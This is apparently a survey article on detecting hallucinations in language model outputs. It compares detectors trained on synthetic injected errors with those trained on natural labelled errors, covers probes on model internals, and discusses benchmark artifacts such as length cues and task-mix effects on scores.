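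The other tests kept the patterns the same and changed either the model that wrote the errors or the dataset. F1 averaged 0.846 when a different model had written the test errors, and 0.867 on conversations from a dataset outside the training data. Some individual drops were large. On OpenDialKG, for example, F1 fell from 0.977 to 0.651 when detectors trained on errors by Llama 2 13B were tested on errors by other models.

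Because hand-written patterns limit the method to errors that someone thought of, Xie and colleagues also had a model propose patterns. The model was given only sound replies, so it had to predict what might go wrong. It proposed five broad patterns, including false facts, self-contradiction and a lack of common sense. Detectors then scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on errors by the model that had written their training data, which suggests that these errors were easy to spot.

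Scores on new datasets depended heavily on the training set. Detectors trained on ReDial or SalesBot had F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.98 on the other two datasets. Those trained on OpenDialKG scored 0.67 on both of the others, for every pattern. A detector that flags every reply gets the same score when half the replies are hallucinated, since its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. The detectors trained on OpenDialKG had probably learned some feature that separated hallucinated from sound replies only in that dataset. This result is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' conclusion that their pipeline works whatever the source of the patterns.

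Every error in these tests came from a prompt that asked for one. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns may not cover all hallucinations and that the scores don't necessarily match performance in production.

### HAD and its eleven types

In *HAD* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues, a different group from the one that combined ten datasets of summaries, built a detector for a much wider range of tasks. The paper was published in 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. The detector uses 11 types of hallucination taken from earlier research. Seven concern faithfulness, which a detector can judge from the input and output alone, and four concern facts about the world. The table gives the largest HAD model's F1 for each type on the project's own test set.

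| Group | Type | What goes wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Task type inconsistency | The output does a different task | 63.1 |
| Faithfulness | Task requirement inconsistency | It ignores a required length, format, subject or tone | 47.1 |
| Faithfulness | Contradiction with input | It conflicts with the material provided | 71.4 |
| Faithfulness | Baseless information | It adds something where the task allows no additions | 84.8 |
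| Faithfulness | Information omission | It leaves out details that the task requires | 70.7 |
| Faithfulness | Contradiction within output | It conflicts with itself or reasons badly | 74.5 |
| Faithfulness | Structural incoherence | It repeats itself or breaks off | 89.7 |
| Factuality | Factual recall error | It gets a single fact wrong | 35.9 |
| Factuality | Factual inference error | It confuses or wrongly connects several facts | 26.9 |
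| Factuality | Fabricated entity | It invents a thing, name or concept | 81.5 |
| Factuality | Fictional attribution | It makes up a claim about something real | 70.5 |

The list includes faults that are not hallucinations in the usual sense. An output can omit a detail, repeat a sentence or ignore a word limit without stating anything false or unsupported.

To make training data, Xu, Hu and colleagues took correct outputs from existing datasets for tasks such as summarisation, dialogue, story writing and school mathematics. They decided by hand which error types could occur in each task. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the definition of one type and three examples, and told it to rewrite each output with one error in a single span of text. GPT-4o also checked each result against written criteria, using a second prompt, and 82.3% passed.

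Some of the resulting errors are slight. In the paper's example of a contradiction with the input, the answer has "Imposters Syndrome" where the question had "Imposter Syndrome".

The training set contained 90,172 examples, with about two hallucinated outputs for every non-hallucinated one. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on it: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Each of the resulting HAD models names the type of error, marks the wrong span and writes a corrected output in one pass. A fourth model, HAD-14B-Binary, does the same without naming the type.

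The test set, HADTest, comes from the same pipeline. Xu, Hu and colleagues checked a sample of the synthetic errors themselves, edited or discarded those that didn't meet the criteria, and added an equal number of correct outputs, for a total of 2,248 examples. Only 66% of the sampled errors passed before editing, which suggests that many of the training errors would have failed the same check.

On HADTest, HAD-14B correctly judged whether an output contained a hallucination in 89.1% of cases. GPT-4o scored 63.1%, even though it had generated the errors and its prompt included the definitions. HAD-14B was weakest on recall and inference errors, which it often classified as correct statements. When the researchers added a retrieved Wikipedia passage to its input, F1 rose from 26.9 to 52.2 for factual inference errors and from 81.5 to 98.0 for fabricated entities, but only from 35.9 to 37.8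 for single wrong facts. The larger gains are consistent with the model having learned to compare claims with evidence.

Outside benchmarks provide a stricter test. Most of the benchmarks below are parts of HaluEval, whose errors all came from ChatGPT. FaithBench contains summaries by more recent models. Scores are accuracy in per cent, or balanced accuracy for FaithBench.

| Test | Origin of the errors | HAD-14B | HAD-14B-Binary | GPT-4o |
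|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, dialogue | Written on request | 82.3 | 82.2 | 73.6 |
| HaluEval, question answering | Written on request | 86.7 | 92.4 | 86.3 |
| HaluEval, summaries | Written on request | 81.4 | 84.6 | 71.4 |
| HaluEval, general requests | Natural | 79.9 | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| FaithBench | Natural | 51.9 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

HAD's clearest gains are on HaluEval's generated errors, which ChatGPT wrote on request. This is transfer, because HAD's training data used a different list of patterns and a different model to write the errors. But Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval's generated errors as synthetic, and HAD's training errors are synthetic too. HAD-14B also had the best F1 on FactCHD, a set of questions and answers with factual errors, scoring 66.8 against 63.0 for DeepSeek-V3, the best model outside the HAD family.

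The results on natural errors are much weaker. About 19.5% of the responses to general requests contain a hallucination, so a detector that flagged nothing would be about 80.5% accurate. All four HAD models scored below that. They may still be of some use, since a detector that correctly flags some hallucinations but raises an equal number of false alarms is only as accurate as one that flags nothing. On FaithBench, where guessing gives 50%, the HAD models scored between 44.6% and 57.7%, and no other detector in the comparison exceeded 56.7%.

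Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker result on general requests to the wider range of tasks and the use of real model responses. They acknowledge that HAD can handle only one wrong span per output, whereas real outputs often contain several, sometimes of different types. Splitting an output into smaller pieces first might help. They also acknowledge that synthetic errors cannot capture the full variety of natural ones.

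### HalluPeer and a change of injecting model

HalluPeer tests the approach in one difficult setting, peer review. A review mixes opinions with claims about a long technical paper. Lin and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the reviewed paper contradicts it or does not support it.

Lin and colleagues started with nine broad categories from earlier work, including wrong numbers, exaggeration and faulty attribution. Three language models independently divided these into narrower types. The researchers used one model's list as the base and kept a type only if another model had proposed something similar. After experts reviewed the overlaps, 205 types remained. For example, wrong numbers include wrong years, which in turn include the wrong year in a citation. Language models proposed these types, whereas the short list behind FactCC came from reading errors in the texts to be checked.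 Lin and colleagues admit that their list may reflect the models' biases.

The reviews come from two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and cover 12,000 papers. The researchers had a model discard reviews that did not fit the senior reviewer's summary, to avoid starting with faulty text. Qwen3-32B then rewrote single sentences to contain a given type of error and checked that the meaning had changed. It matched error types to suitable sentences, so that only a sentence with a number could receive a wrong number.

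Another copy of Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned as a detector on these data, reached an F1 of 0.90 on whole NeurIPS reviews and 0.91 on single sentences. GPT-5.2, prompted but not fine-tuned, scored 0.68 and 0.71. The detector's F1 fell by at most 0.04 when it was trained on one conference and tested on the other.

Lin and colleagues then had two other models inject the test errors, without retraining the detector. The table shows the detector's F1 on whole reviews, in per cent.

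| Model that injected the test errors | NeurIPS 2024 | ICLR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as in training | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7 | 89.2 |

They conclude that the detector recognises inconsistencies in meaning and does not merely exploit traces in the wording. The test rules out a dependence on patterns specific to Qwen, but little else. In all three versions, the sound sentences came from the original reviews, while a language model had rewritten the hallucinated ones following the same 205 instructions. A detector that had learned to spot machine-edited sentences could therefore score well whichever of the three models injected the hallucinations.

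### Twenty real errors

That shortcut would not work on real reviews, because no model has edited them to insert hallucinations. Lin and colleagues took a detector trained only on synthetic ICLR reviews and tested it on the 1,161 NeurIPS reviews that the two experts had read. The experts, who worked without seeing any detector's output, had found hallucinations in 20 of those reviews.

| Detector | Trained on injected errors | Real errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 |
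|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 20 | 252 (22.1%) |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 19 | 337 (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 16 | 264 (23.1%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 14 | 388 (34.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 20 | 376 (33.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 17 | 3 (0.3%) |

The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 known errors, but only 20 of its 272 alarms were correct. Its perfect recall is weak evidence that the synthetic training helped, because the same model found 19 errors without it and GPT-OSS-120B found all 20. The drop in false alarms is better evidence. After training, the larger Qwen model raised 85 fewer and the smaller one 124 fewer, while recall rose slightly in both. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not trained on the taxonomy, missed three errors but raised only three false alarms.

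Twenty errors is also a small sample. If a detector's true recall is p, and it finds or misses each error independently, it will find all 20 with probability p²⁰. The exact 95% interval runs from 100% down to the value of p at which this probability is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83

The result is therefore compatible with a detector that misses about one real error in six. For Claude's 17 out of 20, the same method gives an interval from 62% to 97%, so the test is too small to show which of the two has higher recall.

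The calculation also assumes that the experts found every error. If they overlooked ten and the detector flagged five of those, its recall would be 25 out of 30, or 83%, and five of its apparent false alarms would be correct. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the two experts agreed, and real errors can be easy to miss. In a separate study of 13,803 NeurIPS reviews, Lin and colleagues found one reviewer who wrote "phi-3" for a language model called Phi-2, and another who said a method minimises a quantity that it actually maximises.

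That second study provides a partial check. Experts inspected 200 passages that the detector had flagged and confirmed 11 errors, or 5.5%. In the first test, a similar share of alarms, 7.4%, were correct, so there is no sign that the experts had overlooked many errors in the reviews the detector flagged. But neither study would reveal an error that both the experts and the detector missed. The 11 confirmed errors show that many of the listed types occur in practice, but not that the list is complete, because a detector trained on the list selected the passages.

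The 20 errors also come from reviews submitted by humans. Lin and colleagues built HalluPeer because AI review assistants may make unsupported claims, but this test does not measure how well the detector finds errors in reviews written by a language model.

### A taxonomy in the prompt

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, tested a taxonomy on a much larger set of errors by language models. The models read a problem in words, such as how to plan deliveries at the lowest cost, and write the equations and code to solve it. A typical error turns "exactly two" into "at most two". The code may still produce the right answer in a particular case, so checking only the answer can miss the error.

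OptArgus uses an expert-written list of 83 error types to guide a general model, rather than training one on synthetic errors. The model checks the goal, variables, constraints and code in separate steps. On 1,266 programs with one injected error each, the system's first diagnosis named the exact type in 40% of cases. It also raised false alarms on about 15% of 484 correct programs.

For the natural test, experts labelled 6,292 outputs from 13 models. OptArgus reached an F1 of 0.617 for whether an output contained an error, while a single prompt with the same taxonomy scored 0.521. The experts' labels imply that at most 39% of the outputs were faulty, so flagging every output would have scored no more than 0.56. OptArgus therefore finds a useful share of natural errors. But because both systems had the taxonomy, comparing them measures the benefit of dividing up the work, not how much the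 taxonomy contributed.

### Errors written on request and natural errors

Transfer to a new injecting model is a weaker result than transfer to natural errors. Every injecting model writes its errors on request, so testing on a new one doesn't show whether a detector can find natural errors.

HAD's scores on HaluEval suggest that the difference between injected and natural errors matters, because ChatGPT produced both kinds in that benchmark. HAD was trained on GPT-4o's errors, yet it did well on errors that ChatGPT wrote on request. On ChatGPT's natural responses, it was right no more often than a detector that never flags an error. The tasks also differed, so the origin of the errors may explain only part of the gap. HalluPeer offers more encouraging evidence of transfer from injected to natural errors, but that evidence is based on 20 mistakes by human reviewers.

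## The view that detectors must learn from the target system's own errors

A second group of researchers would expect HAD's weak results on natural errors. They hold that every generator and task has its own mix of errors, and that a detector learns the mix in its training data. On this view, a list of error types written for one setting directs the detector to the wrong errors in another, even if the definitions are good. They propose collecting outputs from the system that the detector will check, having people label the errors, and training the detector on the labeled outputs.

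Simple arithmetic shows how much the mix can matter. A detector's recall is the average of its recall on each type of error, weighted by how common the type is:

recall = Σ wₖ rₖ

Here wₖ is the share of errors of type k, and rₖ is the share of those that the detector catches. Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong names and numbers but only 30% of unsupported additions. If wrong names and numbers make up 80% of errors and unsupported additions make up 20%, its recall is 0.78. If the shares are reversed, its recall is 0.42. Recall can also fall while the shares stay the same, if the errors within each type become harder to spot.

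### Two kinds of news summary

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, in which Goyal and Durrett (2021) asked whether synthetic errors resemble the ones summarizers make. They used two collections of news articles. CNN/DailyMail summaries have several sentences and reuse much of the article's wording. XSum, the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues annotated, has one-sentence summaries that condense and rephrase the article.

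Their scheme has four categories. Entity errors concern names, quantities and dates, event errors concern who did what, and noun phrase errors concern other descriptions, such as an invented adjective. The fourth category covers garbled or repeated text. Each of the first three divides into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. In one of their examples, an article about Apple mentions a lawyer, Paul Anastassiou, and a phone company, Telstra. A summary that refers to "Paul Telstra" contains an intrinsic entity error, and one that adds a press conference contains an extrinsic event error.

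The two researchers classified the errors themselves, in 100 XSum summaries by BART and 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by a range of models. On 50 summaries that both read, they agreed 74% of the time about which words were wrong. When both marked the same words, they chose the same category 84% of the time.

The errors differed greatly between the two collections. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic, partly because its training summaries often contain facts missing from the article. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of summaries contained an error. Most of the errors were intrinsic event errors, which arise when a model shortens a sentence or merges two. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

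Neither kind of synthetic data in the study matched these patterns. The first came from FactCC's rules for corrupting sentences, and almost all of its intrinsic event errors were swapped pronouns. For the second, Goyal and Durrett had a model paraphrase correct summaries and took its tenth-best output, assuming that any new information in it was probably wrong.

They trained three detectors on each kind. The first judged the summary as a whole. The second, DAE, judged each grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject, and flagged the summary if any link lacked support in the article. The third was a version of DAE that needed labels only for whole summaries. The table gives the range of their scores. Guessing would score 50%.

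| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | New synthetic errors of the same kind | 91–98% |
| Synthetic | Real CNN/DailyMail summaries | 64–77% |
| Synthetic | Real XSum summaries | 51–54% |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | Real XSum summaries | 66–79% |
| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | Real CNN/DailyMail summaries | 56% at best |

Detectors with near-perfect accuracy on synthetic errors scored about 75% on real CNN/DailyMail summaries and close to chance on XSum. Longer training steadily raised accuracy on synthetic errors, but accuracy on real CNN/DailyMail summaries fluctuated.

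The human labels helped far more than the synthetic data, with far fewer examples. Each synthetic training set had at least 40,000 examples, but 2,000 labelled XSum summaries raised DAE's score on XSum to 78.7%. Labelling individual words helped a great deal, since the detector that judged whole summaries reached only 65.6% on the same data. Goyal and Durrett then trained a new summarizer, ignoring the words in its training data that DAE flagged. In human ratings of summaries of 50 articles, the average factuality score rose from 37.4 to 46.5 out of 100.

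In the last row of the table, natural errors from a different task were less useful for training than synthetic errors from the target task, which counts against the conclusion that natural errors simply make better training data. On CNN/DailyMail, the best detector trained on natural XSum errors scored 55.9%, while the best one trained on synthetic CNN/DailyMail errors scored 76.7%. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because different people labelled the two test sets, possibly to different standards.

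The "target system" could mean the generator or the task. Goyal and Durrett tested whether a detector needs data from the target generator, because labelling the output of every new summarizer would be prohibitively expensive. For each of four XSum summarizers, they trained the DAE detector once with some of that summarizer's output and once with none. Leaving it out slightly raised the score for three summarizers and lowered it by 2.6 points for the fourth. So within this one task, the detector did not need to train on the target generator's own errors, but all four summarizers had been trained on the same articles, so they probably made similar mistakes.

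### Older and newer summarizers

Generators built years apart may differ more. Tang and colleagues divided the summaries in their combined dataset into three groups by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest models predate the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The middle group contains early Transformers. The newest group contains BART, PEGASUS and T5, which were current when the researchers began this kind of work but are now old. They then scored nine detectors, four of which were different prompts for ChatGPT, on each group.

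On CNN/DailyMail, the five other detectors averaged about 10 points lower in balanced accuracy on the newest summaries than on the oldest. The drop was 1.5 points for QuestEval and almost 19 for QAFactEval, which also works by asking and answering questions. The four ChatGPT prompts lost about 16 points on average. Tang and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each age group, so badly placed thresholds are unlikely to explain the decline.

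A mismatch in training data cannot be the whole explanation either, because nobody had trained ChatGPT on the older summarizers' errors for this task, and its scores fell furthest. The newer errors were probably just harder to find. The oldest models made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, that later models mostly avoid. The broad mix of errors changed little. Extrinsic errors made up about half of all errors on CNN/DailyMail, falling slightly over time, and stayed at about 70% on XSum. In the formula above, the rₖ fell while the wₖ barely moved, so someone who checked only whether the taxonomy still fitted would have missed the decline.

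On XSum, three of the four comparable detectors did slightly better on the newest summaries than on the oldest, and the ChatGPT prompts did best on the middle group. DAE, which had trained on human labels for older XSum summarizers, scored highest on the newest XSum summaries, at 73.1%, but only 59.4% on the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries. Its training on older generators still helped with newer ones on the same task, but helped much less on a different task.

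### Making synthetic errors more lifelike

FactCC's rules are crude, so their failure on XSum doesn't show that all synthetic errors would fail. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) tried to generate better synthetic errors by training a model to make the kinds of mistakes summarizers make.

Their program extracts the verbs from an article and its human-written summary, along with the people, things and places attached to them. It blanks out parts of the summary and trains a small language model, T5, to restore the original wording from a shuffled list of the extracted pieces. To produce an intrinsic error, the program removes the correct pieces from the list after training, so the model has to fill the blank with something else from the article. To produce an extrinsic error, it also removes them during training, so the model learns to invent the missing wording. In one example,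 "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" becomes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges".

Utama and colleagues trained a classifier on a general entailment dataset plus 100,000 of their own examples. It averaged 74.2 out of 100 on four sets of real summaries. The same classifier averaged 69.0 when an equal number of FactCC examples replaced theirs, and 51.4 when trained on the entailment data alone.

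More lifelike errors therefore closed part of the gap, but the details also support learning from the target's own errors. Removing the intrinsic errors from the training data lowered performance by 5.0 points, while removing the extrinsic ones lowered it by 2.2. Utama and colleagues explain this by citing Goyal and Durrett's finding that intrinsic errors dominate on CNN/DailyMail, the source of most of their test summaries. Their generator had also learned from CNN/DailyMail. The smallest gain over FactCC's data, 1.6 points, was on QAGS, which takes about a quarter of its summaries from XSum. The generated errors worked best where they resembled the target's, and someone had to examine the target's errors first to know what they were like.

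Realistic errors also have less reliable labels. A rule that swaps a number almost always makes a sentence false, but a model asked to fill a gap may guess the right words. When the researchers checked 200 examples by hand, 14% of the supposed intrinsic errors and 19% of the supposed extrinsic ones were consistent with the article. But the false summaries were harder to recognise from their style. A classifier that never saw the article could tell them from real summaries 69% of the time, compared with 82% for FactCC's data.

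### Natural errors by language models

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, applied the remedy to language models by labelling natural errors at scale. They collected 17,790 responses from six models, which answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from structured data, and summarized news. Two annotators marked the hallucinated words in each response, and a third person reviewed cases where the two differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses as a whole and on 78.8% of the marked passages.

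The taxonomy has four types because a hallucination can either conflict with the source or add baseless information, and either kind can be evident or subtle. For the ferry, "60 passengers" would be an evident conflict, while "a popular ferry" would be a subtle addition. True additions also count as hallucinations, but they are marked so that users of the dataset can exclude them.

The models date from 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the differences between the models are still instructive. The table shows the share of responses with at least one hallucination, calculated from the published counts.

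| Generator | Questions | Restaurants and bars | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 26% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 86% | 46% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 95% | 31% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 84% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 93% | 65% |

Even which model hallucinates more often depends on the task. Mistral 7B hallucinated less often than Llama 2 7B when answering questions, but considerably more often when summarizing. The mix of hallucination types also varied by task, with baseless additions outnumbering conflicts overall and most clearly in answers to questions.

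Niu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 13B as a detector on about 15,000 of the responses. On the remaining 2,700, it reached an F1 of 0.787, compared with 0.634 for GPT-4 Turbo, which was prompted but not trained for the task. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the hallucinated responses, but fewer than half of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. Its score was only slightly better than the 0.60 that flagging every response would have earned if 43% of the test responses were hallucinated, as in the whole dataset.

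A modest model trained on natural errors thus clearly beat a much stronger one without such training. But the test data came from the same six generators, three tasks and group of annotators as the training data. The result shows that training on a system's own errors works where developers can do it, but not whether the benefit carries over to a different generator or task. A detector could also score better on this test by recognising the task, since restaurant and bar descriptions contain hallucinations more than twice as often as the other outputs.

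*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) compares seven finished detectors on 6,500 examples from 18 sources and shows how much their performance depends on the task. The researchers work at Quotient AI, whose detector came first with an accuracy of 0.82. Two others followed at 0.81. The results of these three detectors differ much more on single sources, as the table shows.

| Source | Quotient Detections | Bespoke Minicheck 7B | Patronus Lynx 8B |
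|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of short sentences (SNLI) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Summaries of government reports | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The three detectors have similar averages, but on long reports one is nearly always right and another is barely better than chance. Emery and colleagues attribute much of this difference to length. Quotient Detections and Minicheck check each sentence separately and flag too much in long summaries, possibly because it is unclear what a sentence's pronouns refer to when it is read alone. Emery and colleagues also suspect that some detectors were trained on some of the sources.

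HalluMix provides weaker evidence about natural errors. The researchers created its hallucinated summaries by pairing human-written summaries with unrelated documents, which produces a much cruder error than a wrong date. They also added ten irrelevant passages to every faithful example but to none of the hallucinated ones, so a detector that reacts to irrelevant text may score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

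### Changing the generator or the subject

Two studies from 2026 separate the effect of a new generator from the effect of a new subject. Both examine detectors that read a model's internals, training them on one setting and testing them on all the others.

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot with Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from seven benchmarks on general knowledge, conversation, arithmetic, code and software tool use. For each model, the researchers trained three kinds of probe, including SAPLMA, on a fifth of the examples and tested every probe on the remaining answers from all three models. The probes did well on the model they were trained on but performed close to chance on the other two.

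A larger experiment with eight generators from the same three families confirmed this. Four detectors of this kind averaged an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52 on a family left out of training. They did clearly better, averaging between 0.64 and 0.68, when Deng and colleagues kept the generator and left out one of the seven benchmarks instead.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that each generator has its own errors, because probes have a separate reason to fail. Suppose two generators both wrongly answer that the Orrin ferry carries 60 passengers. A detector that reads the text gives both answers the same score because its input is the same. A probe reads the model's activations instead, and the 500th number in one model's activations has no fixed relation to the 500th number in the other's, because each model developed its internal representations during its own training. The weights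 that the probe learned for one model are therefore meaningless for the other, even though the error is identical.

To measure how far the representations differ, Deng and colleagues found the ten examples most similar to each example in one model's activations, then counted how many were also among the ten most similar in another model's. The overlap was between 3% and 11%, well above the 0.2% expected by chance but still small. They think this mismatch explains the failed transfer, but note that the comparison doesn't prove it because the two experiments also used different training data. Either way, near-chance scores for probes on a new generator are poor evidence that its errors are of new types.

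Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, did the reverse, keeping the generator and changing the subject. Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in certain layers were enough to predict hallucinations on general knowledge questions. To test whether such "hallucination neurons" also predict hallucinations on other subjects, they gave five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions in each of six domains. They trained a probe on each domain, using a method that keeps only the most useful neurons, and tested each one on all six. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five models.

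| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.86** | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | **0.80** | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | **0.81** | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | **0.80** | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | **0.59** |

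Probes averaged 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. The gap was at least 0.16 for all five models. The one partial exception was transfer between law and science, where probes kept a good part of their accuracy in both directions. Each probe was trained and tested on the same model, so differences between models' internal representations cannot explain this failure, though they might explain the pilot's.

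However, the domains differ in task as well as subject. General knowledge questions ask for a fact, but the financial task is to label the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task is to decide whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong label is a hallucination only in a loose sense. The difference in tasks may also explain why some probes did worse than chance, such as one trained on code that scored 0.21 on moral questions. If most of a model's mistakes in one domain are a wrong "yes", and most in another are a wrong "no", a probe that has only learned to recognise "yes" will succeed in the first and rank answers backwards in the second. Vaddi and Vaddi instead suggest that the same neurons play opposite roles in different domains. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 questions.

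Their finding of poor transfer between tasks stands, but their broader conclusion that each domain has its own population of hallucination neurons is doubtful. When they repeated the training on a single domain with a different random seed, the selected neurons overlapped by only about 47% on average, so different selections need not mean different mechanisms. Switching the selected neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by just 0.2 percentage points. In medical question answering, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found that 500 neurons picked at random from a layer did almost as well as their best probes, which reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86. The signal seems to be spread over many interchangeable neurons.

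### Where transfer across generators held

If mismatched representations are a large part of the problem, a detector should transfer better when its input means the same thing for every generator. This is true of detectors that read only text, and HalluPeer's stayed accurate when a different model injected the errors. Two detectors from 2026 apply this idea to signals from the generator itself and test it on natural answers.

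CHORD, the detector that Deng and colleagues built after their pilot, learns from the activations' values and from how far apart activations are at different layers, at different words and in different parts of the list. It uses these distances because they are more alike across models than the raw values. Training repeatedly treats one of the source models as new and favours changes that improve detection on that model. CHORD averaged an AUROC of 0.80 on families left out of training, compared with 0.72 for the best method that needs no training. It came first in all 56 combinations of generator and benchmark. The researchers did not test it on a new generator and a new benchmark at once.

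Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, used word probabilities, which some closed models also provide. Their detector, GURI, uses the ten most likely candidate words at each step of the answer. Earlier detectors of this sort used only the probabilities, so they could not distinguish a model split between "big" and "small" from one split between "big" and "huge". GURI also receives a code for each candidate word, and each word's code is the same for every generator.

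For each of three question datasets, the researchers trained GURI on answers from one of three open models and tested it on answers from another. It beat the best simple confidence score for the new model in 17 of the 18 combinations. In five, it also beat a detector that was trained on the new model's own answers and used their probabilities but not their words. The labels are rough, since an answer counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the text, even after the point where the model would normally have stopped. But rough labels alone seem unlikely to explain such consistent transfer.

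GURI transferred much less well to a new task. In two of the datasets the models answer from memory, and in the third they receive a passage to read. In transfers between the third dataset and either of the others, GURI's average AUROC was close to the chance level of 0.5, at 0.53 with the same generator and 0.51 with a different one. Goldshtein and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in other ways, so the passage may not be the only cause.

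## The view that benchmark scores mostly reflect how the benchmark was made

Many of the detectors described so far did well on data like their training data but performed close to chance on a new task. This may be because each task has its own errors, or because the detectors never learned to recognise errors. Some researchers think the second problem is common because benchmarks contain construction artifacts, which are features left over from making a benchmark that let a detector predict the label without detecting the error.

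### How a benchmark gives its labels away

Suppose a developer builds a test for hallucination detectors using questions about ferries. People write the correct answers as short phrases, such as "up to 40", and a language model writes the false ones as full sentences, such as "The Orrin ferry can carry up to 60 passengers." A detector can score almost perfectly on this test by flagging any answer that contains a verb. In a product where one model writes every answer as a full sentence, the same detector would flag every answer, including the correct ones.

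Some real datasets have cues that are nearly as obvious. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions. Each pair has one hallucinated and one faithful answer to the same question. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer has fewer than 28 words, while the median faithful answer has 25. A rule that flags every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the hallucinations and pass at least half of the faithful answers, for a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75.

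The labeling method can also distort benchmark scores. Many studies count an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently fell below 0.3, even when they were correct. Such labels raise the score of any detector that responds to length. One such detector is EigenScore, which measures how much a model's activations vary over several answers. Its scores for Mistral had a correlation of 0.89 with length. On one set of questions, its AUROC fell from 0.87 with ROUGE labels to 0.67 with labels from GPT-4o-mini, and perplexity's fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The paper reports the perplexity drop as 45.9%, but it divides by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual,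 gives 31%.

Length can also be a real sign of error. With the judge's labels, Mistral's wrong answers still tended to be longer than its correct ones. Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for perplexity. These answers were real attempts to answer the questions correctly, so the link may well hold in real use, though a detector that relied on it would be crude.

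### A rule that looks only at the task

RAGTruth's mix of tasks creates another artifact, because its descriptions of restaurants and bars contain hallucinations far more often than its other outputs. To measure the effect, Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every description, regardless of content, and nothing else. On Llama 2 7B's answers, the rule had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for two versions of ReDeEP, the leading method at the time.

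The published results imply the following counts for Llama 2 7B's 450 test answers.

| Task | Hallucinated | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and bars | 123 | 27 |
| Questions | 52 | 98 |
| News summaries | 51 | 99 |
| Total | 226 | 224 |

The rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and passes 197 of the 224 sound ones (88%). Because it gives only a yes-or-no output, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, which is 0.71.

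Because of these counts, a detector can also score higher overall than on any single task. In 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares, the two answers come from different tasks. A detector that ranks descriptions above everything else gets 24,231 of the pairs right and 2,781 wrong. The next table shows AUROC for each task and for all three together.

| Detector | Questions | Restaurants and bars | News summaries | All |
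|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

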